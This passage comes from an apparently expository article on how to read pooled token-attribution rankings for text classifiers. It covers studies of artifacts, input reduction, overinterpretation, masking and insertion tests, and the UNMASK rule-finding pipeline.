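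On abusive comments, following the workers' answers increased gender bias on both the original dataset and a second one. The workers had kept features for phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive and also mention women. The stricter rule again reduced bias on most measures, but it lowered F1 by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on the second.

This is the best evidence that a plausible list can make a model look sounder than it is. The word "surgical" made the whole word cloud look reasonable, so readers accepted "his" along with it. A pooled ranking lists each token separately, so "his" would have its own line, but a reader may still skip over it to "surgical" and "surgery".

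Word clouds also don't show which class the model treats a feature as evidence for. Some workers read one cloud as positive, while the network used it as evidence for a negative review. The same misreading can happen with any list made from unsigned scores.

### Trusting sensible lists and dismissing strange ones

Researchers can mistake plausibility for faithfulness too. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), software practitioners rated how faithful and how useful a set of attributions was, and the two ratings did not differ significantly. The paper takes this to mean that participants found faithful explanations useful. A simpler reading is that participants were judging plausibility in both ratings.

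There is less evidence that readers make the opposite error, blaming the attribution method for a strange list. Jacovi and Goldberg claim that highlighted punctuation can lower trust, but they did not test this on readers, and the claim concerns trust in the model rather than in the method. The participant who marked down a highlighted full stop is a small example of the error, and the sentiment effect suggests that it is common. A direct test would be to show people a faithful list for a model shown to rely on punctuation, then ask what they think went wrong.

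A strange list can also be wrong about what the model uses. Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the planted tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For dog breeds, plain gradients scored 0.71 with a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 with one that ignored it. Anyone looking at the second map would have wrongly concluded that the model relied on the tag.

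### Stories that come after the list

Someone who sees "always" near the top of a list for contradictions can probably explain it within seconds, and could have explained "sometimes" just as quickly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people treat highlights as if a person had made them, and so assume the highlights serve a purpose, such as summarizing the text or justifying a decision.

The closest observation comes from *CoAX* (2026), which describes how 20 students reasoned about a model's decisions on data with five attributes. Some used earlier examples to decide which class each important attribute favoured, since the importance scores didn't show this, then added up the influences in their heads. Others learned patterns in the scores and ignored the attributes' values. Inferring the missing direction is a modest kind of storytelling, and words offer far more material for it than five attributes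 do.

In a study of fake-review detection, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants strongly preferred prose explanations to highlighted words, and some asked for notes on why particular words mattered. Attribution scores cannot provide those notes because they measure only how much a word contributed, not why.

Several recent tools use language models to write explanations of token scores. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes one that gives a language model a picture of the scores and a written summary of the highest ones. The model turns these into an explanation, which the tool checks for faithfulness.

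Language models in such a system seem to reproduce the numbers accurately. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested language models on explaining credit-risk classifiers. The language models reproduced a feature ranking perfectly when they were given it along with strict instructions on the output format. Without the ranking, they had to infer what mattered from the prompt and from general knowledge. A language model that explains why a listed token matters has to infer the reason in much the same way, because the list doesn't include reasons.

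*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) contains an accidental example. The paper's software gives a language model the text, the prediction and the SHAP scores, and tells it not to add or reorder words. Zia and Malik say one of the resulting explanations shows how an Urdu term becomes offensive through the language around it. But the classifiers they describe add up fixed weights for single words and pairs of adjacent words, so the surrounding language could hardly have changed what the term contributed, except through a word next to it. The explanation is therefore a poor account of the classifier, even if it describes the comment well. Zia and Malik have not yet evaluated these explanations, and they warn that fluent text can sound authoritative whether or not it is faithful.

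### When the display is at fault

Sometimes a list looks meaningless because the software has drawn it wrongly. Zia and Malik's paper is mainly about how SHAP and LIME plots display Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are written from right to left. The scores are correct, but older versions of Matplotlib, the plotting library behind these charts, draw the letters in the wrong order. The same error in English would turn "reward" into "drawer". The charts also fail to join the letters in Urdu, Arabic and Persian, which can make a word unrecognizable.

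To measure the damage, they drew 200 high-scoring words per language and had a text-recognition program read them back. The character error rate is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the result, divided by the length of the word. Reading "grest" for "great" gives 0.2. Many programmers use a workaround that joins and reorders the letters before plotting, so the study tested that as well, with Matplotlib versions from before and after a major change in June 2026:

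| Language | Default, old version | Workaround, old version | Default, new version | Workaround, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Persian | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Hebrew | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Urdu | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

The new version reorders the letters itself. If a program still applies the workaround, the letters get reversed twice and the labels become unreadable, without any error message. The workaround never helped with Urdu, because it relies on special characters that the Urdu font lacks. The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew come mostly from the recognition program, which makes mistakes on those scripts even when the text is drawn correctly.

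Zia and Malik's own software gave the same low error rates with both versions, although its bars still run from left to right. They did not test human readers, so the error rates measure only how well a machine can read the labels, not how much better people understand the corrected plots. They also point out that a fragment of a word in Arabic script has no valid form on its own. For languages written in this script, word pieces are therefore worth merging before plotting, even if the analysis keeps the separate scores.

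English lists have milder versions of the problem. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early language model, marks a preceding space with "Ġ", so a ranking may contain both "Ġgreat" and "great". These are different tokens, and the model can treat them differently, but "Ġgreat" looks like a corrupted form of "great".

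## When meaningless-looking tokens are real evidence

A list can also look meaningless because the classifier really uses punctuation and function words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues probably found such a classifier when they searched for unknown artifacts in DWMW17, a dataset of 25,000 tweets labeled "hate speech", "offensive" or "non-toxic". Earlier research had found that public hate-speech detectors give higher toxicity scores to posts in African American English, so there was reason to suspect that these systems use the wrong cues.

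The researchers trained BERT on 5,000 of the tweets, and it reached 91.1% accuracy. They read the training tweets that most influenced its errors and saw nothing odd. They then pooled token rankings over the misclassified tweets, probably fewer than 200 of them. With Integrated Gradients scores for those tweets, the top tokens were ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&". With training-feature attribution, they were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". The researchers excluded words in a hate-speech lexicon from both lists because they considered them genuine signs of toxicity.

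To test the lists, they took tweets that contained a listed token, replaced it with BERT's mask token and counted how many predictions flipped:

| Token | white | you | the | is | . | : | @ | ! | & | trash | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped (%) | 33.3 | 13.6 | 12.7 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

Masking "the" flipped seven times as many predictions as masking a random token.

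### How far the masking results go

The random baseline does not match the listed tokens for frequency, so the comparison is less fair than it looks. People often type exclamation marks in rows. If the researchers masked every copy at once, a tweet with "!!!!" lost four tokens while a tweet in the baseline lost one. If each masked token independently flips 1.8% of predictions, masking four flips 1 − 0.982⁴ = 7.0%, which is close to the 7.6% for "!". Repetition doesn't explain the result for "the", which would have to occur seven or eight times in a typical tweet to reach 12.7%.

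The baseline may also come from easier tweets. Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't say whether they masked tokens in all the tweets or only in the misclassified ones. A classifier is usually less sure of its mistakes, so almost any edit would flip more of them than of its correct predictions. A better comparison would mask equally common words that aren't on the lists, such as "a" or "to", in the same tweets.

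A masked tweet is also unusual text, and a model may behave erratically on it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing random tokens and found that using the mask token was one of the two least disruptive. On SST2, replacing the tokens' embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than masking did. The random baseline in the tweet experiment also used masks, so their oddness alone should have raised the baseline's figure too.

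The table also doesn't give the direction of the flips. With three labels, a change from "offensive" to "hate speech" counts the same as a change to "non-toxic", so the table shows that "the" affects predictions, but not that it makes tweets look toxic. The paper also gives no counts, so 33.3% could mean one tweet in three or a hundred in three hundred.

These tokens are not necessarily artifacts. Insults often address somebody, so "you" may be a weak but valid sign of abuse in any realistic collection of tweets. "White" and "trash" together form an insult, and masking either word breaks it up. "@" and ":" could come from retweets, which traditionally begin with "RT @username:". If retweets were more often toxic in this dataset only because of how it was collected, those two tokens would be good candidates for artifacts.

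Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that PMI and the competency statistic also rank "is", ".", "trash" and "the" highly, and they take this as confirmation. The agreement is evidence that the correlation exists in the training data, but nobody checked whether it would be absent from ideal data. Still, the results make it hard to dismiss "the", "is" and "you" as noise from the attribution method.

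### A fragment of a disguised swear word

Ebert and colleagues traced a stranger token to the training data. Their classifier of Wikipedia comments labelled the harmless comment "::: fine with me . ck" as toxic, and "ck" had the highest score. They represented each comment by a vector that keeps only its five highest token scores, as in their clustering experiments, and looked up the most similar training comments labelled "toxic". In the nearest ones, the writers had broken up swear words with punctuation or spaces. BERT's tokenizer splits "f*ck" into "f", "*" and "ck", so "ck" occurs in many abusive comments.

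"Ck" is therefore a reasonable sign of disguised swearing. The classifier errs by giving the fragment so much weight when the rest of the word is missing. Reading the comment alone would not have revealed this.

They repeated the search more systematically. In a sample of 200 misclassified comments, they found 28 predictions surprising, and looked up five neighbours for each. The table shows how many of the 28 errors they could explain, depending on what they used to measure similarity:

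| Similarity based on | Errors explained (of 28) |
|---|---|
| The five highest attribution scores | 22 |
| Each word's PMI with the predicted class | 20 |
| The average of the token embeddings | 9 |
| BERT's final representation of the CLS marker | 6 |

So most of the puzzling errors had a likely source in the training data, but word statistics were almost as good as attribution scores for finding it. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that they judged for themselves what counted as surprising or as a good reason, and that the difference between 22 and 20 may not be significant.

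The search is also bound to find matches, because the neighbours of a comment dominated by "ck" will usually contain "ck". It covers only toxic comments, so it can't show how often the token occurs in harmless ones. The disguised swear words are convincing because they explain why "ck" would be associated with toxicity, which a shared comma would not. Deleting "ck" from the comment and rerunning the classifier would show whether it caused the error, but Ebert and colleagues don't report doing this.

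### Confident predictions from scraps

In these cases, the odd tokens appeared among ordinary words that the classifier could also use. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed the ordinary words to see what a model could do without them. Their method, input reduction, defines the importance of word xᵢ as the drop in the probability of the predicted label y when that word is missing:

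g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

The program deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats this as long as the prediction stays the same. To save time, the researchers estimated importance with gradient × input, which chose the same words as testing each deletion. They also used beam search, which explores several orders of deletion at once, to find the shortest possible remainder.

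The program reduced one question in a reading test, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to "did". The model still gave the right answer from the accompanying paragraph, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the program left about 2.3 words of each question in that test, 1.5 words of each hypothesis in SNLI, and 2.3 words of each question about images.

Feng and colleagues then took 200 correctly answered examples per task and gave the original and reduced versions to different groups of crowdworkers. Another test showed people the reduced version next to a random selection of the same number of words and asked which they preferred:

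| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred reduced to random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading test (SQuAD) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| Questions about images | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

The models, by construction, gave the same answers to both versions. To people, most of the remainders looked about as sensible as random words.

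Input reduction shortened only the question, so the model still had the whole paragraph about Tesla. It may have chosen the phrase that looked most like an answer, without relying on "did". A word's importance can also change sharply as other words are removed. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. A ranking pooled from complete questions might therefore contain none of the words that survive input reduction.

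Another example gives better evidence of how the model handles complete questions. The question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named a practice site for each of the two teams. The program deleted the word "Broncos" first. Without it, the question doesn't identify a team, yet the model's answer and confidence hardly changed, so the model was apparently not using the one word that determines the answer. The absence of such a word from a pooled ranking can be as informative as an odd word at the top.

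Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, because the models were never trained to give uncertain predictions on questions that make no sense. When they fine-tuned the models to give uncertain predictions on reduced inputs, accuracy on normal inputs stayed about the same, while the reduced questions in the reading test grew to five words on average. Human scores on those questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs didn't help.

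Overconfidence may not be the full explanation, at least for SNLI. When the researchers gave 150 reduced hypotheses to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Guessing would match only about a third of the time, so the result suggests that both models had learned some of the same cues from the data. Gururangan and colleagues had already shown that single words in SNLI hypotheses often indicate the label.

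### Overinterpretation in images

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did a similar experiment with pictures. They looked for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f_c is the probability of the predicted class, x_S is the image with every pixel outside S masked, and τ is a chosen confidence level, such as 0.99. The procedure masks one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose masking lowers f_c least. For the larger images in ImageNet, it uses gradients to mask many pixels at once.

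From each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, they kept the 5% of pixels that lasted longest, about 51 of 1,024. A standard network classified 92.5% of these remnants correctly, the same accuracy as on whole images. It did no better than chance when given a random 5% of pixels. Four people who tried to classify the remnants got 19.2% right on average, compared with about 94% for people on whole images.

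Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in patterns that mean nothing to a person. In ImageNet, the pixels sufficient to classify a pizza lay mostly on the plate and the table, and those for traffic lights included patches of sky. They defend explanations that look like nonsense, since a faithful method should show such patterns if the model relies on them.

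### Do the scraps explain the original prediction?

The usual objection is that a one-word question or an image with 95% of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data. Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. If we explain its predictions by replacing the word with a mask token, every explanation depends on what the classifier predicts for the mask alone. The classifier never learned anything about the mask, so that prediction depends largely on accidents such as the random seed. The explanations therefore partly reflect those accidents, while people expect them to reflect what the model learned from data.

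Carter and colleagues replied by training new networks only on the 5% remnants of the training images, so that remnants were no longer unfamiliar. These networks classified about 92.5% of the test remnants correctly, compared with 50% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. With 10% remnants of ImageNet images, accuracy was 71.4%, only about six points below the original model's accuracy on whole images. They concluded that the patterns are genuine regularities in the data.

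A later result weakens this reply. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed that the positions of the selected pixels can reveal the class, whatever colour the pixels are. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and an attribution method picks out the object, a new network can read the answer from the mask alone. A network they trained on masks without any pixel values reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for whole images. Their masks came from gradient methods, so the leak in the overinterpretation experiment could be larger or smaller. But that experiment also chose pixels to support the first network's prediction, so the choice itself could carry information about the class. Retraining a text classifier on the top-scoring words of each text would have the same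 flaw.

A different objection applies even if the remnants are familiar to the model. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) describes a search of four random ImageNet images for pixels sufficient to produce each of five random labels, such as "gibbon" and "shovel". For every combination of image and label, a small set of pixels produced the label with over 90% confidence. The search therefore works more like an attack on the model than an explanation, because pixels that are sufficient for some label need not be what the model used for its original prediction.

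Carter and colleagues' own transfer test fits this reading. One network correctly classified 94.8% of its own CIFAR-10 remnants, but three other networks correctly classified only 26–29% of them. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that many different patterns in the data are predictive. It could also mean that many of the remnants exploit quirks of a single network, which seems less likely for the SNLI remnants that transferred well.

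Hase and colleagues tried to fix the problem during training by adding a second copy of each text, with the same label but most of its tokens missing. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. They then searched at random for the small sets of tokens that best preserved each prediction. On SNLI, an ordinary BERT model was 1.5 points more confident on those sets than on the full text, while a BERT model trained the new way was 15.4 points less confident. The change was small on the other datasets in the comparison, so a few tokens were still enough to support a prediction there.

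Hase and colleagues trained models to give the original label for reduced texts, which is nearly the opposite of Feng and colleagues' remedy of training models to be unsure about them. Both methods change the model, so neither can show what the original model would have done if its training had prepared it for such inputs.

Models can make confident predictions from text that people cannot interpret, so a token's strangeness is no reason to discard it from a pooled ranking. But the reduced inputs come from a search, and they show what is enough for a prediction rather than what produced it. The tweet experiment, even with its imperfect baseline, is better evidence that a model relies on odd tokens in ordinary text, because a tweet with one word masked is much closer to a normal input than a question reduced to "did".

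### A signal that readers miss

Stop words can also carry information that is valid but hard for a person to notice. Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, trained a Swedish BERT model to tell whether a speech in parliament came from a Social Democrat or a Moderate, the country's two main parties. They first removed most references to parties and politicians. The model was right 78% of the time. Two human annotators who tried 100 speeches were right 58% and 56% of the time, little better than chance.

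A simple logistic regression on single words reached 77%. Its weights show directly which words it uses, without an attribution method. The predictive words included "sjuka" (sick) and "arbetslösa" (unemployed), but also "det" (the), "också" (also) and "synnerhet" (in particular). A person reading one speech would never notice that one party says "also" slightly more often, but a model trained on over 100,000 speeches can learn this difference.

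As with the star ratings in film reviews, whether such a word is legitimate evidence depends on the task. A difference in style helps sort speeches by party, but it distracts a political scientist who wants to measure policy positions. Saynova and colleagues also warn that the stop-word patterns may come from a few frequent speakers rather than from a party as a whole. In that case the patterns, like artifacts, would fail on new politicians.

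### Four explanations for an odd token

An odd token near the top of a list may therefore be there because the model relies on an artifact, or because the token is a legitimate signal that the reader misses. It may also owe its place to a bias in the attribution method or to a pooling rule that favours frequent tokens. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Masking the token in real texts | Score after retraining on shuffled labels | Further prediction |
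|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on an artifact | Flips more predictions than masking equally common tokens | Falls | The token misleads the model in texts from a source where it no longer goes with the label |
| The token is a legitimate signal | Flips more predictions than masking equally common tokens | Falls | The token still goes with the label in texts from other sources |
| The attribution method is biased | Flips no more than masking equally common tokens | Stays high | The token drops when a different kind of method supplies the scores |
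| The pooling rule favours frequent tokens | Flips no more than masking equally common tokens | Stays high | Equally common tokens rank beside it, and they all drop under an average per occurrence |

An artifact and a legitimate signal have the same effects inside the model, so experiments on the model alone cannot tell them apart. Someone has to look at other data or think about the task.

More than one explanation can apply to the same token. For the misclassified tweets, Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined rankings, which gives common tokens more chances to appear, and ".", "you", "@" and "the" are surely among the most common tokens on Twitter. The absence of "a" and "to" is only weak evidence that frequency isn't the whole explanation, because each list has just six tokens. The masking results are stronger evidence, and they suggest that "the" has some real effect in addition to any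 advantage from its frequency.

Carter and colleagues faced a similar mixture when they pooled the positions of the selected pixels into heatmaps, the image equivalent of a pooled ranking. One CIFAR-10 network appeared to favour the bottom edge of the image, but this was because of how their procedure broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. On ImageNet, the selected pixels clustered along the borders, which they attribute to the model's reliance on backgrounds. But the faster procedure they used for ImageNet also selected many edge pixels when they tried it on CIFAR-10. They reply that every selected set is sufficient for the prediction, whichever procedure found it. That is true, but the procedure can still strongly affect the shape of the heatmap.

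Artifacts can also be ordinary words. In *Unraveling the Mystery of Artifacts in Machine Generated Text*, Pu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that the traces text generators leave for detectors to find appeared more in content words than in stop words, and more among the frequent words of the vocabulary. A list full of sensible nouns therefore needs as much checking as one full of commas.

### What a cleaned list would have hidden

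Many people delete stop words and punctuation from a ranking before they read it. With the tweets, this would have removed every token in the first list (".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&") and left only "white" and "trash" in the second. Of the ten tokens that Pezeshkpour and colleagues masked, "trash" had the smallest effect. Cleaning the lists would have kept it and deleted eight tokens whose masking flipped more predictions.

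Other filters would have hidden the other cases. Dropping tokens of one or two letters would remove "ck". Merging word pieces back into "f*ck" would make the list more readable but would hide why the fragment can trigger the classifier without the rest of the word. Ebert and colleagues removed punctuation when they listed the top terms of their film-review clusters, but for some reason the slash remained. Requiring every token to contain a letter would have removed all five top terms of the star-rating cluster.

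It was sensible for Pezeshkpour and colleagues to remove the obvious words, those in a hate-speech lexicon, from their lists when searching for artifacts. But "@" and "you" may lead the list only because higher-ranked words were removed, and a reader cannot tell whether these two tokens came just behind the slurs or far below them. Reporting each token's original rank would have made this clear.

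In the Swedish study, cleaning would have given a misleading picture of how the classifier handles most speeches. Saynova and colleagues took the ten words with the highest LIME scores in each of 2,000 speeches and used word embeddings to place them on a scale from generic to political. The explanations leaned towards generic words in 1,789 speeches and towards political words in 211, though these counts are rough because the dividing line is somewhat arbitrary. Someone who saw only words like "tax increases" and "unemployment insurance" would conclude that the model classifies speeches by their policy content, when in most speeches it seems to rely more on generic words.

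The model was also right more often when its explanation was mostly political (88% of speeches) than when it was not (79%). Saynova and colleagues therefore keep the generic words and sort them along with the rest. Their list for the Moderates, ordered by average LIME score per occurrence, starts with "left-wing government" and "poverty alleviation" and ends with "as" and "one". This order lets social scientists start at the top and people looking for artifacts start at the bottom.

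## Testing whether the model relies on a listed token, and whether it should

Suppose "8" has passed every check so far. We still need to test whether the classifier relies on it, which we can do by editing texts and watching the predictions. Whether the classifier should rely on "8" depends on the task, so answering that takes other data and somebody's judgement.

### What each kind of edit can show

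Take the review "A dull plot, but great acting. 8/10", which a classifier calls positive. There are four main ways to test the rating:

| Edit | Example | A large change suggests | A small change can also mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask or delete | Remove "8/10" | The prediction needed the token | Other words support the same prediction |
| Insert | Add "8/10" to a negative review | The token can sway other texts | The token only works with a partner |
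| Swap for a near-synonym | "eight out of ten" | The exact form matters | The model relies on both forms |
| Rewrite, keeping the meaning | "I'd recommend it to anyone" | The pattern matters beyond its meaning | The rewrite left a similar cue in place |

Masking underestimates how much a model relies on a cue when another cue in the text supports the same prediction. If a classifier calls a review positive whenever it contains either "great" or a high rating, deleting one of them from a review that contains both doesn't change the prediction, although the model uses both. Reversing the rating instead of deleting it partly avoids this problem, which may be why reversal flipped many more of BERT's IMDB predictions than deletion did.

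Insertion has a different problem, because the new word can change the correct answer. Adding "terrible" to a review, for example, should make a classifier's prediction less positive. Near-synonyms and rewrites keep the correct answer fixed, but a synonym may be rarer or fit the sentence badly, and a rewrite changes much more than one token.

It also helps to record probabilities as well as flips. A prediction that falls from 0.99 to 0.60 has changed a lot without flipping.

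### Inserting and masking toxic words

Ebert and colleagues used insertion and masking to test a pooled token list from their classifier of Wikipedia comments. They averaged each token's score over the toxic training comments, counting only the five highest-scoring tokens in each comment, and kept the top ten tokens that occurred at least 20 times. For comparison, they used the ten words with the highest PMI with the toxic class and 13 identity terms, such as "muslim", "gay" and "black", from earlier research on biased toxicity classifiers.

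They inserted every word at a random position in each of 10,000 harmless comments and calculated

change(S) = average over words s in S and comments x of [p(toxic | x with s added) − p(toxic | x)]

where S is one of the lists. Then they masked the same words wherever they occurred in the 8,858 toxic test comments.

| List | Average rise after insertion | Average fall after masking |
|---|---|---|
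| Pooled attribution scores | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| PMI | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Identity terms | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The pooled list was best at identifying words that change this classifier's output, even though it shares half its words with the PMI list. But all ten of its words are swear words or insults, such as "idiot" and "stupid". Adding "idiot" to a polite comment can turn it into an insult, so a good classifier's output should change too. The test therefore shows that the classifier relies on these words, but not that it is wrong to do so.

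Ebert and colleagues did not insert neutral words, so we don't know how much of the average effect of 0.06 for identity terms came from adding any extra word. The standard deviation across the terms was 0.08, larger than the average, so a few of them probably had a much bigger effect than the rest.

### Sentences that differ by one word

Mor and colleagues wrote short sentences containing a word from the top ten of a pooled list, added each sentence to all the texts with the opposite label, and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. As a control, they then replaced or dropped the listed word and repeated the measurement.

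| Dataset and class of the listed word | Sentence (control in brackets) | Fall with listed word | Fall with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys, not spam | I was a bit disappointed (unsatisfied) with this game's performance. | 32 | 2 |
| Toys, not spam | It is just a small (usual) item. | 60 | 8 |
| Toys, spam | This store contained classic (board) games. | 52 | 0 |
| Toys, spam | That game's theme is love (animals). | 44 | 6 |
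| Coronavirus, positive | I bought hand sanitizers (sanitizers). | 44 | 2 |
| Coronavirus, positive | People should support (back) others more. | 62 | 1 |
| Coronavirus, negative | People shouldn't fret over this crisis (situation). | 62 | 2 |
| Coronavirus, negative | The pandemic affected crude oil (oil) prices. | 57 | 7 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 52 percentage points with the listed words and 3.5 with the controls. Since the two versions are otherwise identical, the difference must come from the listed word. Buying hand sanitizer is no more positive than buying sanitizer, so the reliance on "hand" looks like a fault. A spammer could also get many reviews past the spam filter by adding "It is just a small item."

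Some controls are better than others. "Unsatisfied" means nearly the same as "disappointed", but "animals" differs in meaning from "love", and "crisis" is more negative than "situation". Mor and colleagues wrote the sentences by hand and don't say how many they tried, so the eight pairs may be unusually striking. Their texts were also at most 200 characters long, so one extra sentence was a large part of the input. The effect would probably be smaller in a long review.

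### Edited texts and matched controls

Edited texts often look unlike the training data, so the objection Hase and colleagues raise about masked inputs applies to these tests too. It is uncertain how far a changed prediction reflects something the model learned from data, though they don't doubt that replacing the token caused the change in that particular trained model.

Their remedy changes the model, but two other precautions leave it alone. Retraining a few copies with new seeds and repeating the test on each shows how much the result depends on the seed. A matched control, meaning an equally strange edit to a token that nobody suspects, deals with part of the strangeness:

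net effect = change after editing the listed token − change after editing the control

If masking "8" flips 12% of predictions and masking a control flips 2%, the general oddness of masks cannot explain the other ten points.

A good control token occurs about as often as the listed token, in similar positions and in the same texts, and plays a similar grammatical role. "Very" would be a poor control for "of", because deleting "very" usually leaves a grammatical sentence and deleting "of" does not. Even a well-chosen control cannot correct for disruption that is specific to the listed token. For example, swapping "bread" for "loaf" may disrupt a model's output in a way that no other swap does.

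### UNMASK, step by step

UNMASK, the rule-finding program by Ravuru and Srivastava, tries to avoid strange texts by having a language model write the edits. In detail, it has four stages:

1. **Proposal.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training texts in batches of 40 and proposes up to five patterns per batch, each written as code. On MNLI this produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after the program had removed duplicates and faulty code.
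2. **Replication.** For each pattern and label, the program calculates the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The ratio must be at least 1.5 and statistically significant in 70% of the texts, and again in the other 30%. The program then keeps the ten best patterns.
3. **Screening.** The program looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the model predicts the pattern's usual label more often there than in texts without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the last stage.
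4. **Verified edits.** GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The pattern's own code checks that it is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without seeing the intended answer. UNMASK counts the pattern as used if the probability of its label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

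All ten MNLI patterns passed the screening for both models. Nine were then confirmed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts across three training runs. The average drops for confirmed patterns were between 7 and 15 points. The three patterns that only BERT used all involve words such as "no" or "never". Since both models trained on the same data, no statistic of the data could have predicted this difference.

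The one pattern that failed for both models had the highest odds ratio, 10.0, but its failure is weak evidence that the models ignore it. The label's probability fell by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the patterns that UNMASK confirmed for BERT, but the test had only 27 pairs of texts. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that it would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. They still think the models probably don't use the pattern.

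The confirmed patterns are also less certain than they look. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits and found that five had arguably changed the correct label, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". If 10% of edits changed the label, a perfect model would lower the old label's probability by almost 100 points on those edits and by nothing on the rest. The average drop would be about ten points, which is about the size of many of the measured effects. But RoBERTa's predictions barely moved on the same edits for the three patterns that only BERT used, so changed labels can't explain much of BERT's reaction to those three. This argument doesn't apply to the six patterns that both models used.

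GPT-4o also removed several patterns at once when a text contained more than one. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each measured fall is therefore an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. For online comments, they ran a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, and the number of confirmed patterns for BERT dropped from ten to nine.

### Why UNMASK found nothing in film reviews

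On sentiment, UNMASK confirmed none of the five patterns it could test on SST-2, where the average fall was 0.3 points, and none of the eight on IMDB, where it was 0.7. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result because sentiment words correlate with the label for good reasons. But the rating edits described earlier showed that BERT can rely on star ratings in IMDB.

The two results don't conflict, because UNMASK never tested ratings. All ten of its IMDB candidates were lists of sentiment words, such as "stupid" and "crap" or "superb" and "excellent". A rule based only on whether a review contains a rating could not have passed the replication stage, because ratings are equally common in positive and negative reviews, so the odds ratio would be about 1.

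A rule for high ratings should have done well. Suppose that 300 of 2,500 positive reviews and as many of 2,500 negative ones contain a rating, and that the rating is 7 or more in 270 of the positive reviews and 30 of the negative ones. The odds ratio is then (270/2,230)/(30/2,470), or about 10, higher than any on the IMDB list. Most likely, GPT-4o never proposed a working version of this rule. A pooled attribution ranking could have supplied it, so the two approaches would work well together.

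The result also does not show that BERT ignores sentiment words. Each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, and IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, which leaves plenty of room to express it in other words. If an edit removes "terrible" but the review stays clearly negative, even a classifier that only counted positive and negative words would usually give the same answer. The experiment also used only one training run per dataset.

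### Preference data without a model

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the proposal and replication stages on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. Developers use such benchmarks to evaluate reward models, which help train chatbots by scoring their answers. In the Focus subset, answers of more than 300 words tended to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). Words like "sorry" were associated with preferred answers in Safety (odds ratio 25.5), as was the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" in Math (22.7). In one of the six subsets, none of the 95 candidates passed.

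They describe these patterns as known biases of reward models, but they didn't test a reward model, so the results describe only the benchmark. Some of the patterns are probably legitimate. The best answer to a request for private information is often a refusal, and refusals often contain an apology. To find out whether a particular reward model overvalues apologies, someone would have to add "sorry" to bad answers and see whether their scores rise.

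### Letting attribution scores choose the edits

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, use attribution scores to decide which word to edit in each text. Metamorphic testing means changing an input in a way that should not affect the output, then checking whether the output changes. They tested small classifiers of film reviews, news articles and GitHub issues (reports that users file about software). A language model removed or weakened the highest-scoring word, or inserted a distracting one.

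Two automatic checks then filtered the edits. One used an inference model to discard edits where the old and new texts did not entail each other, and the other used GPT-2 to discard edits that made the text much less natural. Without these checks, deleting the top word from SST-2 reviews flipped 17.6% of DistilBERT's predictions. Counting only flips from edits that passed both checks lowered this to 1.7%, so about nine in ten apparent failures came from edits that the checks rejected.

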